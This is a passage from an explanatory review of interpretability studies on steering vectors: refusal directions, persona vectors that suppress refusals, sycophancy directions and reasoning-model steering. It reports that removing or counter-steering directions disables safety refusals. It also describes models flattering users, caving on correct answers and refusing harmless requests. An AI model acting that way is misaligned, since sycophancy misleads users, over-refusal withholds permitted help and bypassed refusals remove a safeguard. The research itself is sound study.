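To find where the persona acts, Zhong and Li added the refusal direction back while the persona steering was active. Adding it to Llama at layer 14 left the refusal rate at 3 percent, whereas adding it at layers 22 and 24 raised the rate to 66 percent. They concluded that the persona stops later layers from expressing a refusal signal that the model still computes. In this account, the persona helps determine whether the model refuses, even though it acts at a later layer than harm detection. The layer 14 result is hard to interpret, though, because adding the refusal direction there may have disrupted the model in some other way.

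They consider another experiment their strongest evidence. Removing the activation's component along the persona direction restored Llama's refusal rate to 97 percent, while removing the component along a random direction left it at 2 percent. But they removed the persona component at the same layer where they had just added the persona direction, which mostly undid their edit. The results from later layers are more informative. Removing the component two layers later restored the rate to 86 percent, and removing it four layers later restored the rate to 50 percent. By then, the network had apparently started to convert the persona signal into other changes that removing the component could not reverse.

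The persona and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.18 in Llama, and Zhong and Li take this to rule out direct cancellation. But the persona vector they added was long, so even this slight opposition could have canceled part of the refusal signal. A gate is still a reasonable interpretation, but they identified no components that block refusal when the persona is present. It is also unclear whether a persona in ordinary conversation is ever strong enough to have this effect.

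## Refusal: why different steering vectors have the same effect

Most of the refusal directions described so far come from harmful requests, but models also refuse for other reasons. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B Chat. Six categories concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Four cover incomplete requests, questions with no definite answer, tasks that a text model can't do (such as transcribing audio), and questions that assume the model has a human life. The last comes from a benchmark for mistaken refusals, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous.

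### Eleven directions and one main effect

For each category, the researchers took the difference of means between 32 prompts that a model should decline and 32 that it should answer. In Gemma, pairs of these directions typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and crime were nearly the same (0.92), while those for general safety and incomplete requests were close to perpendicular (0.13). Sampling noise can't explain these differences, because directions computed from different prompts in the same category had average cosines above 0.95.

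Subject matter may explain some of them. A request for hate speech and a request to transcribe audio differ in topic as well as in the reason for declining, and the subtraction keeps both differences. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* avoids this problem with 213 sets of four prompts on the same topic. In each set, one prompt asks for something the model can't know, such as the phone number of an invented person. Another asks for something it shouldn't provide, such as a real person's private number, and the remaining two are answerable versions of these. The paper's two refusal directions had cosines of about 0.70 or more with each other. The general safety direction of Joad and colleagues had cosines of only 0.13 to 0.31 with their four non-safety directions. The two studies used different models and layers, but matching the topics probably accounts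 for part of the gap.

Joad and colleagues next steered the models along each direction as they responded to the same 200 prompts, half harmful and half benign. At full strength, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92 percent of both kinds. The direction from hate speech was no more selective than the one from questions that treat the model as a person. Llama and Qwen behaved similarly, except that the direction for incomplete requests was weaker in Llama and had almost no effect in Qwen. The researchers compare steering to a single knob that increases refusals of harmful and benign requests together.

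Comparing the directions at full strength reveals little, because any two vectors that make a model refuse nearly everything will look alike. At a lower strength, Gemma refused 91 to 99 percent of the harmful prompts and 38 to 82 percent of the benign ones, depending on the direction. The trade-off is therefore similar across directions but not identical. Still, none of the 11 directions made the model refuse more harmful requests without eventually making it refuse benign ones too.

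In these results, clearly more than one direction can change whether a model refuses, but the number of distinct effects those directions have on behavior is much smaller. The phrase "a single refusal direction" combines a claim about the number of directions with a claim about the number of effects.

### The stated reason depends on the direction

The effects do differ in the reason the model gives for refusing. When someone asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along the direction for questions that treat it as a person replied that an AI isn't capable of stealing. With the direction for incomplete requests, it said it didn't understand. With the general safety direction, it called the theft illegal and immoral.

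To measure this, Joad and colleagues used a language model to sort the replies to 25 harmful prompts per direction by the reason each reply gave. The table shows the most common type of reply for five of the directions, and its share.

| Source of the direction | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that treat the model as a person | Inability, 100% | Harm, 48% | Harm, 64% |
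| Tasks beyond the model's abilities | Inability, 100% | Unclear request, 40% | Inability, 84% |
| Incomplete requests | Unclear request, 76% | Unclear request, 60% | No refusal, 60% |
| Hate speech | Harm, 72% | Harm, 88% | Harm, 100% |
| General safety | Harm, 100% | Harm, 80% | Harm, 100% |

The pattern is clear in Gemma and weaker in the other two models. In Gemma, at least, the vector carries information about both the decision to refuse and the type of reason given. As with the yoga reply, the other details must come from elsewhere in the model, which either a gate or a push could explain.

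### Shared and specialized features

Joad and colleagues explain the common effect with SAE features. For each category, they ranked features by how much more often they were active just before the reply on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones. Averaging the vectors of the top ten features gave a new steering vector, which again increased both kinds of refusal. Random features had a much weaker effect. They conclude that the 11 directions are different mixtures of a shared core of refusal features and specialized features that influence the style.

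In each of three layers of Gemma, any two categories shared at least 730 of their top 1,000 features. Lists this long may exaggerate the overlap, because few features are active on any one prompt and many of the 1,000 may barely distinguish refused prompts from answered ones. Yeo and colleagues found only seven features common to all their categories in Gemma 2 2B when they selected features by their estimated effect on refusal.

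The meaning of the shared features is also uncertain. Most of their labels concern harmful or prohibited content, while the specialized features respond to inputs such as audio transcription or requests for exact predictions. But GPT-4 wrote the labels, and they changed with the prompts it saw. One feature appeared to detect requests for malware in one category and requests to translate attached media in another.

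Comparing unanswerable and unsafe questions also suggests that refusals share a signal, with something specific to the type of question added. A classifier trained to tell refused unsafe questions from their answerable versions could also tell unanswerable questions from their answerable versions with 80 to 86 percent accuracy. A classifier trained on the unanswerable questions was only 58 to 63 percent accurate on the unsafe ones, where guessing would give 50 percent. The signal for safety refusals therefore seems to contain more of what the two types share.

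### What remains after removing a direction

Removing a direction, unlike adding it, tests whether refusals depend on it. When Joad and colleagues removed a safety direction from Gemma, it nearly stopped refusing requests in the safety categories. In the four non-safety categories, it still refused 34 to 45 percent of the requests it had declined before. The rates for Llama and Qwen ranged from 11 to 49 percent, but are harder to interpret because the researchers had selected the test prompts based on Gemma's behavior.

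This is the clearest result against a single direction, because no refusals should survive if they all depend on it. But more than half of Gemma's non-safety refusals disappeared, so they depend partly on the same direction as the safety refusals.

The effect of removing a direction varied greatly with the prompts used to compute it. In another test on Gemma, removing the direction for any one category changed at most 14 percent of refusals across a mix of categories, even though adding any of these directions makes the model refuse. Removing a direction computed from all the categories together had a much broader effect.

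A simplified example shows why adding can be so much easier than removing. Suppose later layers respond only to a shared direction $w$, and two steering vectors each combine it with something specific:

$$v_1 = 0.7\,w + 0.71\,a \qquad\qquad v_2 = 0.7\,w + 0.71\,b$$

Here $w$, $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular and have length 1. The cosine between $v_1$ and $v_2$ is about $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$, in the middle of the range that Joad and colleagues typically found. Adding either vector raises the shared value by 0.7, and doubling the strength raises it by 1.4. Removing the component along $v_1$ from an activation that extends 1 along $w$ lowers the shared value by only 0.49, to 0.51, and a removal can't be made any stronger. Adding a vector that partly overlaps with the shared direction can therefore switch on a behavior even when removing its component can't switch the behavior off.

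Mistaken refusals fit this picture less well. Joad and colleagues computed the difference between benign prompts that Gemma refused and those it answered. Its cosine with the main refusal direction was about 0.1, though it reached 0.39 in a check against prompts from another benchmark. The cosine should be high if the main direction represented refusal itself. One explanation is that the main direction mostly represents harm, a possibility Arditi and colleagues raised. Mistaken refusals may also be more varied. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that activations during mistaken refusals spread over more dimensions than those during refusals of harmful requests, so a small set of directions may miss much of the signal.

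### Following a vector through the network

Another way to compare steering vectors is to trace what later layers do with them. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Stephen Cheng, Sarah Wiegreffe and Dinesh Manocha did this for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. They ran each model on the same text with and without steering, then estimated how much each connection from one component's output to a later component's input contributed to the change in the next token. They did this at every position where the two runs favored different tokens, so the results cover whole replies, not just the opening words.

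About a tenth of the connections after the steering layer (900 of 8,790 in Gemma) were enough to recover 85 percent of the steering effect. The remaining connections recovered almost nothing by themselves. Steering therefore works through a specific but fairly large part of the network.

Researchers compared three refusal steering vectors in Gemma and Llama. One was the usual difference of means, another was trained to make example replies more likely, and the third was trained to favor one reply over a contrasting one. The cosine similarities between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, yet their circuits overlapped by about 90 percent. One vector's circuit also recovered most of another vector's effect, while a random circuit twice the size recovered less than 10 percent.

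Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha could set 85 to 96 percent of each vector's entries to zero, depending on the model, and keep most of its effect. The entries that mattered overlapped between the three vectors more than chance would predict. Two vectors can therefore have a low cosine overall and still share a small part that produces most of their effect.

Even within this small part, causing and preventing refusals may depend on partly different entries. When only nine of the 3,072 entries in Llama's difference-of-means vector were kept, subtracting the vector still had most of its original effect, but adding it had almost none.

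The three vectors are also not fully independent of each other. They all act at the same layer, and some of the training examples for the two learned vectors came from a model steered with the difference-of-means vector. Vectors trained to reproduce the same behavior could well work through the same mechanism.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

Attention heads could pass on the effect of steering in two ways. A head first gives each token up to the current position a weight, by comparing a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each token. This is the QK part, and it determines where the head looks. The OV part determines what the head copies from those tokens. In simplified form, the head's output is

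$$\sum_j A_j\, W h_j \qquad \text{with} \quad \sum_j A_j = 1$$

where $A_j$ is the weight on token $j$, $h_j$ is the activation there, and $W$ is a matrix that picks out and transforms what the head copies. Steering could change the weights, the copied content, or both.

To find out which matters, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha blocked one kind of change at a time while steering with the difference of means:

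| What they blocked | Average loss of the steering effect |
|---|---|
| All changes in where heads look | 8.83% |
| All changes in what heads copy | 64% |
| Only the vector's direct contribution to what heads copy | 47% |
| Only the vector's direct contribution to MLP inputs | 45% |

Steering toward or away from refusal therefore works mostly without redirecting attention. This is partly a consequence of how the researchers steered. They added the same vector $s$ at every token, so, ignoring normalization, a head's output becomes

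$$\sum_j A_j\, W (h_j + s) = \sum_j A_j\, W h_j + W s$$

The attention weights add up to 1, so the extra term $Ws$ is the same wherever the head attends. An ordinary harmful request doesn't add the same vector at every token, so heads must attend to the relevant words in the prompt, as Arditi and colleagues observed in Qwen 1.8B. The freezing experiment shows how steering spreads through the network, but natural refusals may depend much more on where heads attend.

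Other forms of steering can redirect attention. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) studies vectors added only to the queries, which directly change the attention weights. A vector added to the residual stream affects queries, keys, values and MLPs together, so its separate effects are harder to isolate. Steering experiments on Gemma by Ferrando and colleagues suggest that attention may also matter more when a model declines to answer because it lacks knowledge.

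### Does the shared circuit act as a gate?

These findings suggest that most of the effect depends on later components responding to the added vector. In the simplest kind of output push, the vector would stay in the residual stream until the end and raise the scores of refusal words directly, so blocking what heads copy or what MLPs read would have made little difference.

The direct route may still matter, and more in some models than in others. Connections that lead straight to the output scores make up 34 percent of Gemma's 100 most important connections, 8 percent of Llama's top 1,000 and 14 percent of Qwen's top 1,500. Some of these connections come from components that have already responded to the vector, so the figures don't measure how much of the effect is direct.

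The vector could also act less directly, with the heads and MLPs turning it into support for refusal words while other neurons continue to compute the ordinary answer. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha found some signs of this when they translated the term $Ws$ into the output words it favors. For one head in Gemma, these words were related to "forbidden" with all three vectors. One of the learned vectors had no readable meaning by itself, but several heads converted it into words such as "never" and "prohibition".

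Words like these could also describe an internal assessment that later layers use to suppress an answer. Telling the two apart would require measuring the neurons that produce the ordinary answer. The researchers did not examine the MLPs this closely, although about half of the most important connections lead into them.

### Several independent directions

Wollschläger and colleagues make the strongest case that refusal has more than one control. Instead of subtracting averages, they trained vectors to meet three conditions: adding the vector causes refusals, removing it reduces them, and removing it leaves replies to harmless requests unchanged. They then looked for whole regions of such vectors, which they call concept cones:

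$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N \qquad \text{with all } \lambda_i \ge 0$$

The vectors $b_1$ to $b_N$ are perpendicular to each other, and every mixture $r$ should control refusal. The researchers found cones with up to five dimensions in versions of Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the mixtures had weak effects, particularly in smaller models.

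Even if many perpendicular vectors cause refusals, the model may have only one refusal mechanism. Suppose later layers respond only to an activation's component along the cone's central axis. In five dimensions, each $b_i$ has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45, with that axis, and every other vector in the cone has a higher one. Adding any of these vectors would therefore increase that component.

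Perpendicular directions can also affect each other. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference of means, and found that removing either direction reduced the activation's component along the other in later layers. Each layer computes its output from the whole residual stream, so it can link directions that don't overlap at an earlier layer.

They therefore introduced a stricter standard. Two directions are representationally independent if removing either one doesn't change how far the activation extends along the other at any layer. They still found several independent directions that affected refusal, though each new one tended to have a weaker effect. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together reduced refusals further, but removing more than four added little. Removing several difference-of-means directions from different layers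 did not produce this further reduction. The researchers conclude that the independent directions capture different aspects of refusal.

This rules out the claim that a model has only one direction that controls refusal, but several independent signals could still contribute to a common decision. In the toy network, three detectors raise the same value $g$ without influencing each other. If $g$ were the sum of their outputs, removing one would lower it and removing several would lower it further, much as in Gemma.

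The experiment also couldn't have found directions with very different effects on behavior, because Wollschläger and colleagues trained all of them toward the same target replies. They generated those replies using the difference-of-means direction, and they acknowledge that this setup may limit how distinct the mechanisms are. Tracing the independent directions through the network would be more informative. If their effects pass through the same circuit, the directions are probably separate inputs to one decision, whereas largely separate circuits would be good evidence for several controls.

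## Sycophancy: several behaviors under one name

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy. It covers more varied behavior than refusal, where the model always declines the request, whatever reason it gives. One form of sycophancy is abandoning a correct answer. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that correctly answered that Tyrannosaurus rex lived closer in time to humans than to Stegosaurus. When the user doubted this and asked "are you sure?", the model apologized and reversed its answer.

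Another form is agreeing with a user's opinion. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) suggested to a steered version of Llama 2 that people should eat only dessert, and the model called this a great idea. Models also flatter users. In an example from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025), a user believes 18 − 12 is 5, and the model replies "You are brilliant" before repeating the wrong answer.

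If one shared representation decided whether a model is sycophantic, changing it should affect all three forms.

### An early steering vector

Panickssery and colleagues produced the dessert reply with a version of the difference-of-means method. They took multiple-choice questions in which the user states an opinion and made two copies of each, one ending with the letter of the sycophantic answer and the other with the letter of the alternative. They averaged the difference between the two copies' activations at that letter across questions, then added the resulting vector at every token after the user's prompt. Subtracting the vector made the model recommend a balanced diet.

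The average effects were less impressive. Llama 2 13B gave the sycophantic answer a probability of 63 percent without steering. Subtracting the vector lowered this to 56 percent, but adding the vector also lowered it, to 60 percent. In the 7B model's open-ended replies, adding the vector raised the average sycophancy score from 0.58 to 1.26 on a ten-point scale, and subtracting it lowered the score to 0.26. The vector came entirely from opinion questions, so these results provide little evidence about flattery or about giving in to users on factual questions.

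### Separating two kinds of agreement from praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues compared sycophantic agreement with genuine agreement, in which the user is right. If $c$ is the user's claim, $y$ the model's answer and $y^*$ the correct answer, then

$$\text{sycophantic: } y = c \neq y^* \qquad\qquad \text{genuine: } y = c = y^*$$

They used simple arithmetic and factual questions, and kept only those that the model answers correctly when the user states no view. Otherwise, a wrong answer might reflect a gap in the model's knowledge rather than sycophancy. They also added praise to some of the responses, whether or not the user was right, and computed a direction for each of the three behaviors.

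In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in early layers, with a cosine of 0.99, but nearly perpendicular by layer 25, with a cosine of 0.07. The praise direction had a cosine below 0.2 with both at every layer. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. However, the activations came from the end of the response, after the model had processed the answer, so the split between the two kinds of agreement may partly reflect whether the answer is true.

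They then steered each behavior separately. The first number in each cell is the change in the targeted behavior, and the second is the largest change in either of the others. Both are in percentage points, averaged over layers.

| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 / 1.0 | 8.7 / 0.4 | 9.3 / 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 / 1.5 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 3.9 / 0.0 |
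| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1 / 0.6 | 7.6 / 2.2 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

Praise does seem to be separate from agreement, but the evidence that sycophantic and genuine agreement have separate controls is weaker than it looks. Before steering, the model agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones, so steering could only raise sycophantic agreement and only lower genuine agreement. A vector that made the model agree with everything would therefore seem to affect only sycophantic agreement, and one that made it disagree with everything would seem to affect only genuine agreement.

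Two harder tests avoid part of this problem. The first uses questions that invite common misconceptions, and Qwen3-30B accepted the user's misinformation in 49.8 percent of its responses even before steering. Steering along the sycophantic direction changed sycophantic agreement 4.5 times as much as any other behavior, and the corresponding ratio for the genuine agreement direction was 2.9. The second uses longer conversations in which the user keeps pressing a false belief. Steering made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier along the sycophantic direction and 0.02 turns earlier along the genuine one, but the number of times it changed its position rose by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10. The two directions therefore have different effects, although the difference is less clear than in the arithmetic test.

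Vennemeyer and colleagues also explain why earlier researchers could steer sycophancy without making these distinctions. A vector computed from examples of several behaviors overlaps with the direction for each one, so steering with it can shift several behaviors together.

### Testing both sides of a topic

A vector that reduces sycophancy is less useful if it also stops the model from agreeing with users who are right. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested this on Llama 3 8B with 25 topics, each with two opposing statements such as "the Earth is flat" and "the Earth is round". The model counted as sycophantic on a topic if it agreed with both statements more than 60 percent of the time. This distinguishes sycophancy from a stable preference. For example, the model agreed 90 percent of the time that books are better than movies but usually rejected the opposite statement.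 Seven topics met this threshold, mostly matters of taste such as cats versus dogs.

Buchan subtracted the average activation before agreement from the average before disagreement, and added the resulting direction at layer 8. Agreement on the sycophantic topics fell from 93 percent to about 10 percent, while agreement with true statements fell from 96 percent to about 83 percent. In separate runs at the same strength, agreement with true statements ended at 72 percent, so the actual drop may be larger. Adding the direction therefore reduces agreement in general, but it has a much larger effect on the sycophantic topics.

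A simple measure predicted how easy. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the rates at which the model agrees with the two statements, then

$$s = \min(p_A, p_B)$$

is high only when the model agrees with both. It had a correlation of 0.88 with the size of the steering effect across the 25 topics, and 0.84 on 12 new ones. Steering mostly removed agreement that hadn't depended on what the user claimed.

The prompt mattered more than the steering. The 93 percent came from a casual prompt that told the model to act as a friend and share its genuine opinion instead of a balanced analysis. Agreement on the same topics was 5 percent with a neutral prompt and 2 percent with one that told the model to answer as an expert. Context can switch this behavior on or off almost completely. However, agreeing about cats and dogs doesn't require the model to contradict a fact.

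The framing also changed the side effects. With half as much steering, agreement with true statements fell by 30 percent under the neutral framing but only 3 percent under the casual one. Buchan suggests that the casual context partly protects factual agreement. But the vector came from casual prompts, so it may work differently in another context.

### How a signal can be readable without being a control

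Buchan also found that the model's activations differ between sycophantic and factual agreement. On a scale where 1 means that two sets of activations vary along the same directions, the two kinds of agreement scored about 0.15, while random splits of the same data scored 0.32. But the steering vector overlapped almost equally with both kinds, and Buchan describes the distinction as one that can be read from the activations but not controlled by steering.

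An invented example with two numbers shows how this can happen. Let the first number measure agreement in general and the second the kind of agreement:

| | Before steering | After adding (−1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Factual agreement | (1, −1) | (0, −1) |

Let disagreement be (0, 0). If both kinds of agreement are equally common, their average is (1, 0), so the vector from agreement to disagreement is (−1, 0). Adding this vector removes both kinds equally. The second number still separates them perfectly, but it averages to zero, so adding the vector doesn't change it.

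Steering along the second number might not help either, because that number may be a by-product that later layers don't use. Similarly, the word "apologies" in a reply is a good sign that a model has given in to the user, but deleting it wouldn't restore the right answer.

The example doesn't explain why factual agreement survives steering so much better, but Buchan offers two possible explanations. The vector's effect may build up differently as the model writes, perhaps because stored knowledge also supports factual agreement. Or the distinction may be clear in a few attention heads but diluted in the residual stream, where the outputs of all components add up.

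### Steering through a few attention heads

Genadi and colleagues provide some evidence for the second explanation. They trained classifiers to detect caving from the residual stream, MLP outputs and individual attention heads of two small models, then steered the models along the directions the classifiers found. The table shows how often each model replaced a correct answer with a wrong one after the user expressed doubt.

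| Where they steered | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| MLP outputs | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Selected attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |

In Gemma, a classifier on the residual stream detected caving with 99.6 percent accuracy, but steering with its direction didn't help. In Llama, steering the residual stream did no better than pushing the heads in a random direction. Only steering the selected heads, most of them in the middle layers, clearly improved both models. On two other sets of questions, the improvement was 1 to 8 percentage points.

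The steering didn't simply stop the models from changing their answers. The reported accuracies imply that after steering, Llama still changed wrong answers to right ones on about 11 percent of all questions, down from 12 percent, and that Gemma did so more often. But the researchers didn't test whether the steered models still agree with users who make true claims, so they haven't answered Buchan's question.

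The attention heads that best detected caving in Gemma attend mainly to the user's doubt and the model's own apology. Genadi and colleagues suggest that steering makes the model pay less attention to them. However, adding a vector to a head's output changes what that head passes on without changing the attention it has already computed.

In a repeat of the Tyrannosaurus question with steering, the model still apologized and told the user they were right to question it, but then gave the correct answer. This is hard to explain if steering only made apologetic words less likely. Steering could instead act as a gate that stops the user's doubt from overriding the fact, but the correct answer was already in the conversation, so the model may have copied it.

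### A signal that disappears under stricter testing

In even smaller models, the signal itself may be largely missing. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions and challenged each answer in four scripted ways. When the first answer was right, the models switched to a wrong one 42 and 43 percent of the time.

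The researchers looked in the activations at the last token before the second answer for a direction that predicts this switch. They measured success with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen case of caving scores higher than a randomly chosen case of holding firm. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A pilot with 52 examples from Qwen produced a promising 0.81. But each activation has 1,536 numbers, and with so few examples, the difference of means can separate almost any two arbitrary groups.

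They therefore added several checks:

- They tested the direction only on questions they had not used to compute it. Splitting up the four challenges to one question would have leaked information, because those conversations begin identically.
- They shuffled the labels within each question and repeated the analysis 20 times, to learn what score meaningless labels produce.
- They ran the same analysis on a signal that is certain to exist, namely whether the prompt contains a challenge at all.
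- They decided in advance that a usable direction must reach 0.70.

With the full data, the score was 0.58 for Qwen, barely above the threshold from shuffled labels, and 0.55 for Llama, which was below it. The known signal scored 1.00 in both models, so the method can find a strong direction when one exists.

Aamir and Bin Adil had planned to intervene on the direction only if it passed the prediction test, so they ran no causal test. They note that a signal could still exist in attention heads, in larger models or in a form that a single direction can't capture. Poor prediction also doesn't prove that steering would fail, because a vector can change a behavior without indicating when the behavior occurs naturally.

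### Steering with a skeptic

Vectors for general roles illustrate this last point. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, took ready-made persona vectors, each the difference between a model's activations when it plays a role and when it acts as its usual assistant. Nobody had built these vectors from examples of sycophancy, though the researchers used such examples to choose the steering strength. They measured sycophancy on philosophical questions as

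$$S = \log p(\text{the user's answer}) - \log p(\text{the other answer})$$

On average, vectors for three roles (Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge) lowered $S$ 68 percent as much as a targeted sycophancy vector in Gemma 2 27B and 98 percent as much in Qwen3 32B. But they reduced how often Gemma chose the user's answer by an average of 9.2 percentage points, slightly more than the targeted vector's 8.9. In Qwen, they reduced this rate by an average of 13.0 points, compared with 20.9 for the targeted vector. The Judge vector accounts for much of that gap, since it lowered Qwen's rate by only 4.4 points.

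Random vectors also lowered $S$ in Qwen, by 0.76 on average, compared with 1.82 for Skeptic, so part of the effect in Qwen may come from disturbing the model in any direction. Random vectors had little effect in Gemma. In both models, the role vectors were nearly perpendicular to the targeted vector, with cosines below 0.17 in absolute value.

The role names only partly predict what the vectors do. Roles such as Peacekeeper did not reliably make the models more sycophantic. Steering toward Contrarian reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but steering away from it was what reduced sycophancy in Qwen. Skeptic and Judge did not make Qwen dispute everything. In a small test, it still gave the correct fact in response to all 16 true and false claims.

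In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for 171 emotion words from short stories and found that such vectors influence how sycophantic Claude Sonnet 4.5 is. *The Geometry of Yes*, a 2026 forum post, reports that a vector for happy, loving and proud increases sycophancy in Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B.

The post then tests whether a desire for approval explains this. A vector for approval-seeking and people-pleasing raised sycophancy from about 20 to 80 percent in Qwen. But removing its overlap with the positive emotions left a vector that lowered sycophancy, the opposite of what the label "people-pleasing" suggests, while the replies stayed warm.

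Some of these controls affect more than sycophancy. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) describes a direction for emotional arousal that makes models agree with users more and refuse fewer harmful requests. OpenAI has described a "provocative" feature that affects undesirable validation. These results fit one part of the gating view, that shared representations influence which behavior a model expresses, but they don't show that any of these vectors causes sycophancy in ordinary conversations.

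### Why the studies disagree

Model size could explain why the two smallest models have no usable direction, but nobody has applied the same checks to larger ones. Size can't explain the other conflicts, because several of the studies used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 or 3.1 and still reached different conclusions.

The definition of sycophancy matters in some models. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, kept the method the same and compared caving on facts with giving up a neutral position to endorse the user's opinion. In Gemma 3 12B, the two steering vectors had a cosine of 0.84, and each worked about as well on the other behavior as on its own. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine was −0.11. The opinion vector changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 percentage points, while the factual vector changed it by only 19.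 Detection followed the same pattern:

| Classifier | AUROC in Gemma | AUROC in Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Trained on facts, tested on opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Trained and tested on opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Trained on opinions, tested on facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

Whether these are one behavior or two therefore depends on the model. This matters in practice because using two separate vectors in Llama reduced opinion sycophancy to 7 percent, compared with 14 percent for a combined vector.

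Differences in method probably account for more of the conflict. Baez and colleagues, like Vennemeyer's group, read activations after the model had replied, when the text already shows whether it gave in to the user. Aamir and Bin Adil read them before the reply, so they had to predict what the model would do, which is much harder. The same model could therefore give a high score after the reply and a low one before it.

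The form of the intervention matters as well. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, tested whether stronger steering steadily produces more of the intended effect in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For a single added vector, the average rank correlation between strength and effect was −0.12, where 1 would mean a perfectly steady increase. Their own method splits an activation's difference from a reference point $\mu$ into a part $p$, which lies within 100 to 150 directions related to sycophancy, and a remainder $q$. It then rescales both:

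$$h \rightarrow \mu + \beta^2 p + \beta q$$

This raised the correlation to 0.92, which suggests that one vector controls sycophancy poorly. But the method also rescales everything outside the chosen directions, so the gain may not come from those directions alone. Single vectors can also work steadily over a narrower range of strengths. Baez and colleagues found that they had nearly linear effects in Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models Chen and colleagues tested. Chen and colleagues used a wider range, which included strengths at which Gemma's accuracy collapsed.

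The conflict between separate and general agreement directions also looks smaller when we compare the methods. Buchan averaged all agreement together and steered at layer 8. Vennemeyer and colleagues separated agreement with true claims from agreement with false ones and found that the two share a direction in early layers, so their results would predict a general agreement vector at layer 8. Researchers could test whether later layers allow separate control by applying both groups' vectors to one model, using questions on which neither kind of agreement is already near its minimum or maximum.

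## Reasoning models: learning when to use a skill

Steering a finished model can't easily separate a skill from the decision to use it, because the model already has both. Researchers can also try to separate them by comparing a model before and after a stage of training. A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers turn it into a reasoning model, or thinking model, by training it to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. If this training mainly teaches the model when to use skills it already has, the base model should do much better when something else makes those decisions for it.

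There are two common ways to train a reasoning model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts many problems, and training makes the attempts that reached the right answer more likely. In distillation, the model learns to imitate reasoning that a stronger model wrote. Distillation can teach steps that the model would never produce by itself, whereas RL can only reinforce what the model already does at least occasionally.

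In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared five distilled versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with five ordinary models on 100 tasks. The distilled models wrote about twice as much (27.6 sentences per response versus 14.4). They were also more likely to express uncertainty, test examples and backtrack (abandon one approach for another, often after a word such as "Wait"). For three of the distilled models, the researchers computed a difference-of-means vector for each behavior. Adding the vector made the behavior more common, and subtracting it made the behavior less common. Reasoning models therefore have steerable directions for these behaviors, but the experiment doesn't show what their base models lacked.

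### A hybrid of two models

The same researchers addressed that question in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026). They built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text and the reasoning model determines when and how to steer it.

The researchers first needed a list of the steps that make up reasoning. They had each reasoning model answer questions from many subjects, averaged its activations over each sentence, and trained a small SAE on the averages. These SAEs had 5 to 15 features, compared with thousands in a typical SAE, and at most three could be active for any sentence. A language model then read the sentences that most activated each feature and gave the feature a name. The resulting categories include "Problem Decomposition", "Performing Calculations" and "Answer Declarations".

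Next, they optimized one steering vector per category in the base model. They ran the base model over text from the reasoning model and found the tokens where the base model would have predicted a different token. The SAE assigned each of these tokens to a category. Training then adjusted that category's vector, along with a small network that sets its strength, to make the base model more likely to predict the reasoning model's token.

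When the hybrid solves a new problem, both models read the text so far. If they prefer the same next token, the hybrid writes it. If they disagree, the SAE reads the reasoning model's activations and picks the most active category $c$, and the base model's activation $h$ changes as follows:

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha(h, c)\, v_c$$

Here $v_c$ is the category's vector and $\alpha$ is the strength. The base model then produces the token. Venhoff and colleagues call the rule for choosing the moment and the category a "reasoning heuristic". This rule is far more complicated than the heuristics in arithmetic neurons because it depends on everything the reasoning model has computed about the problem.

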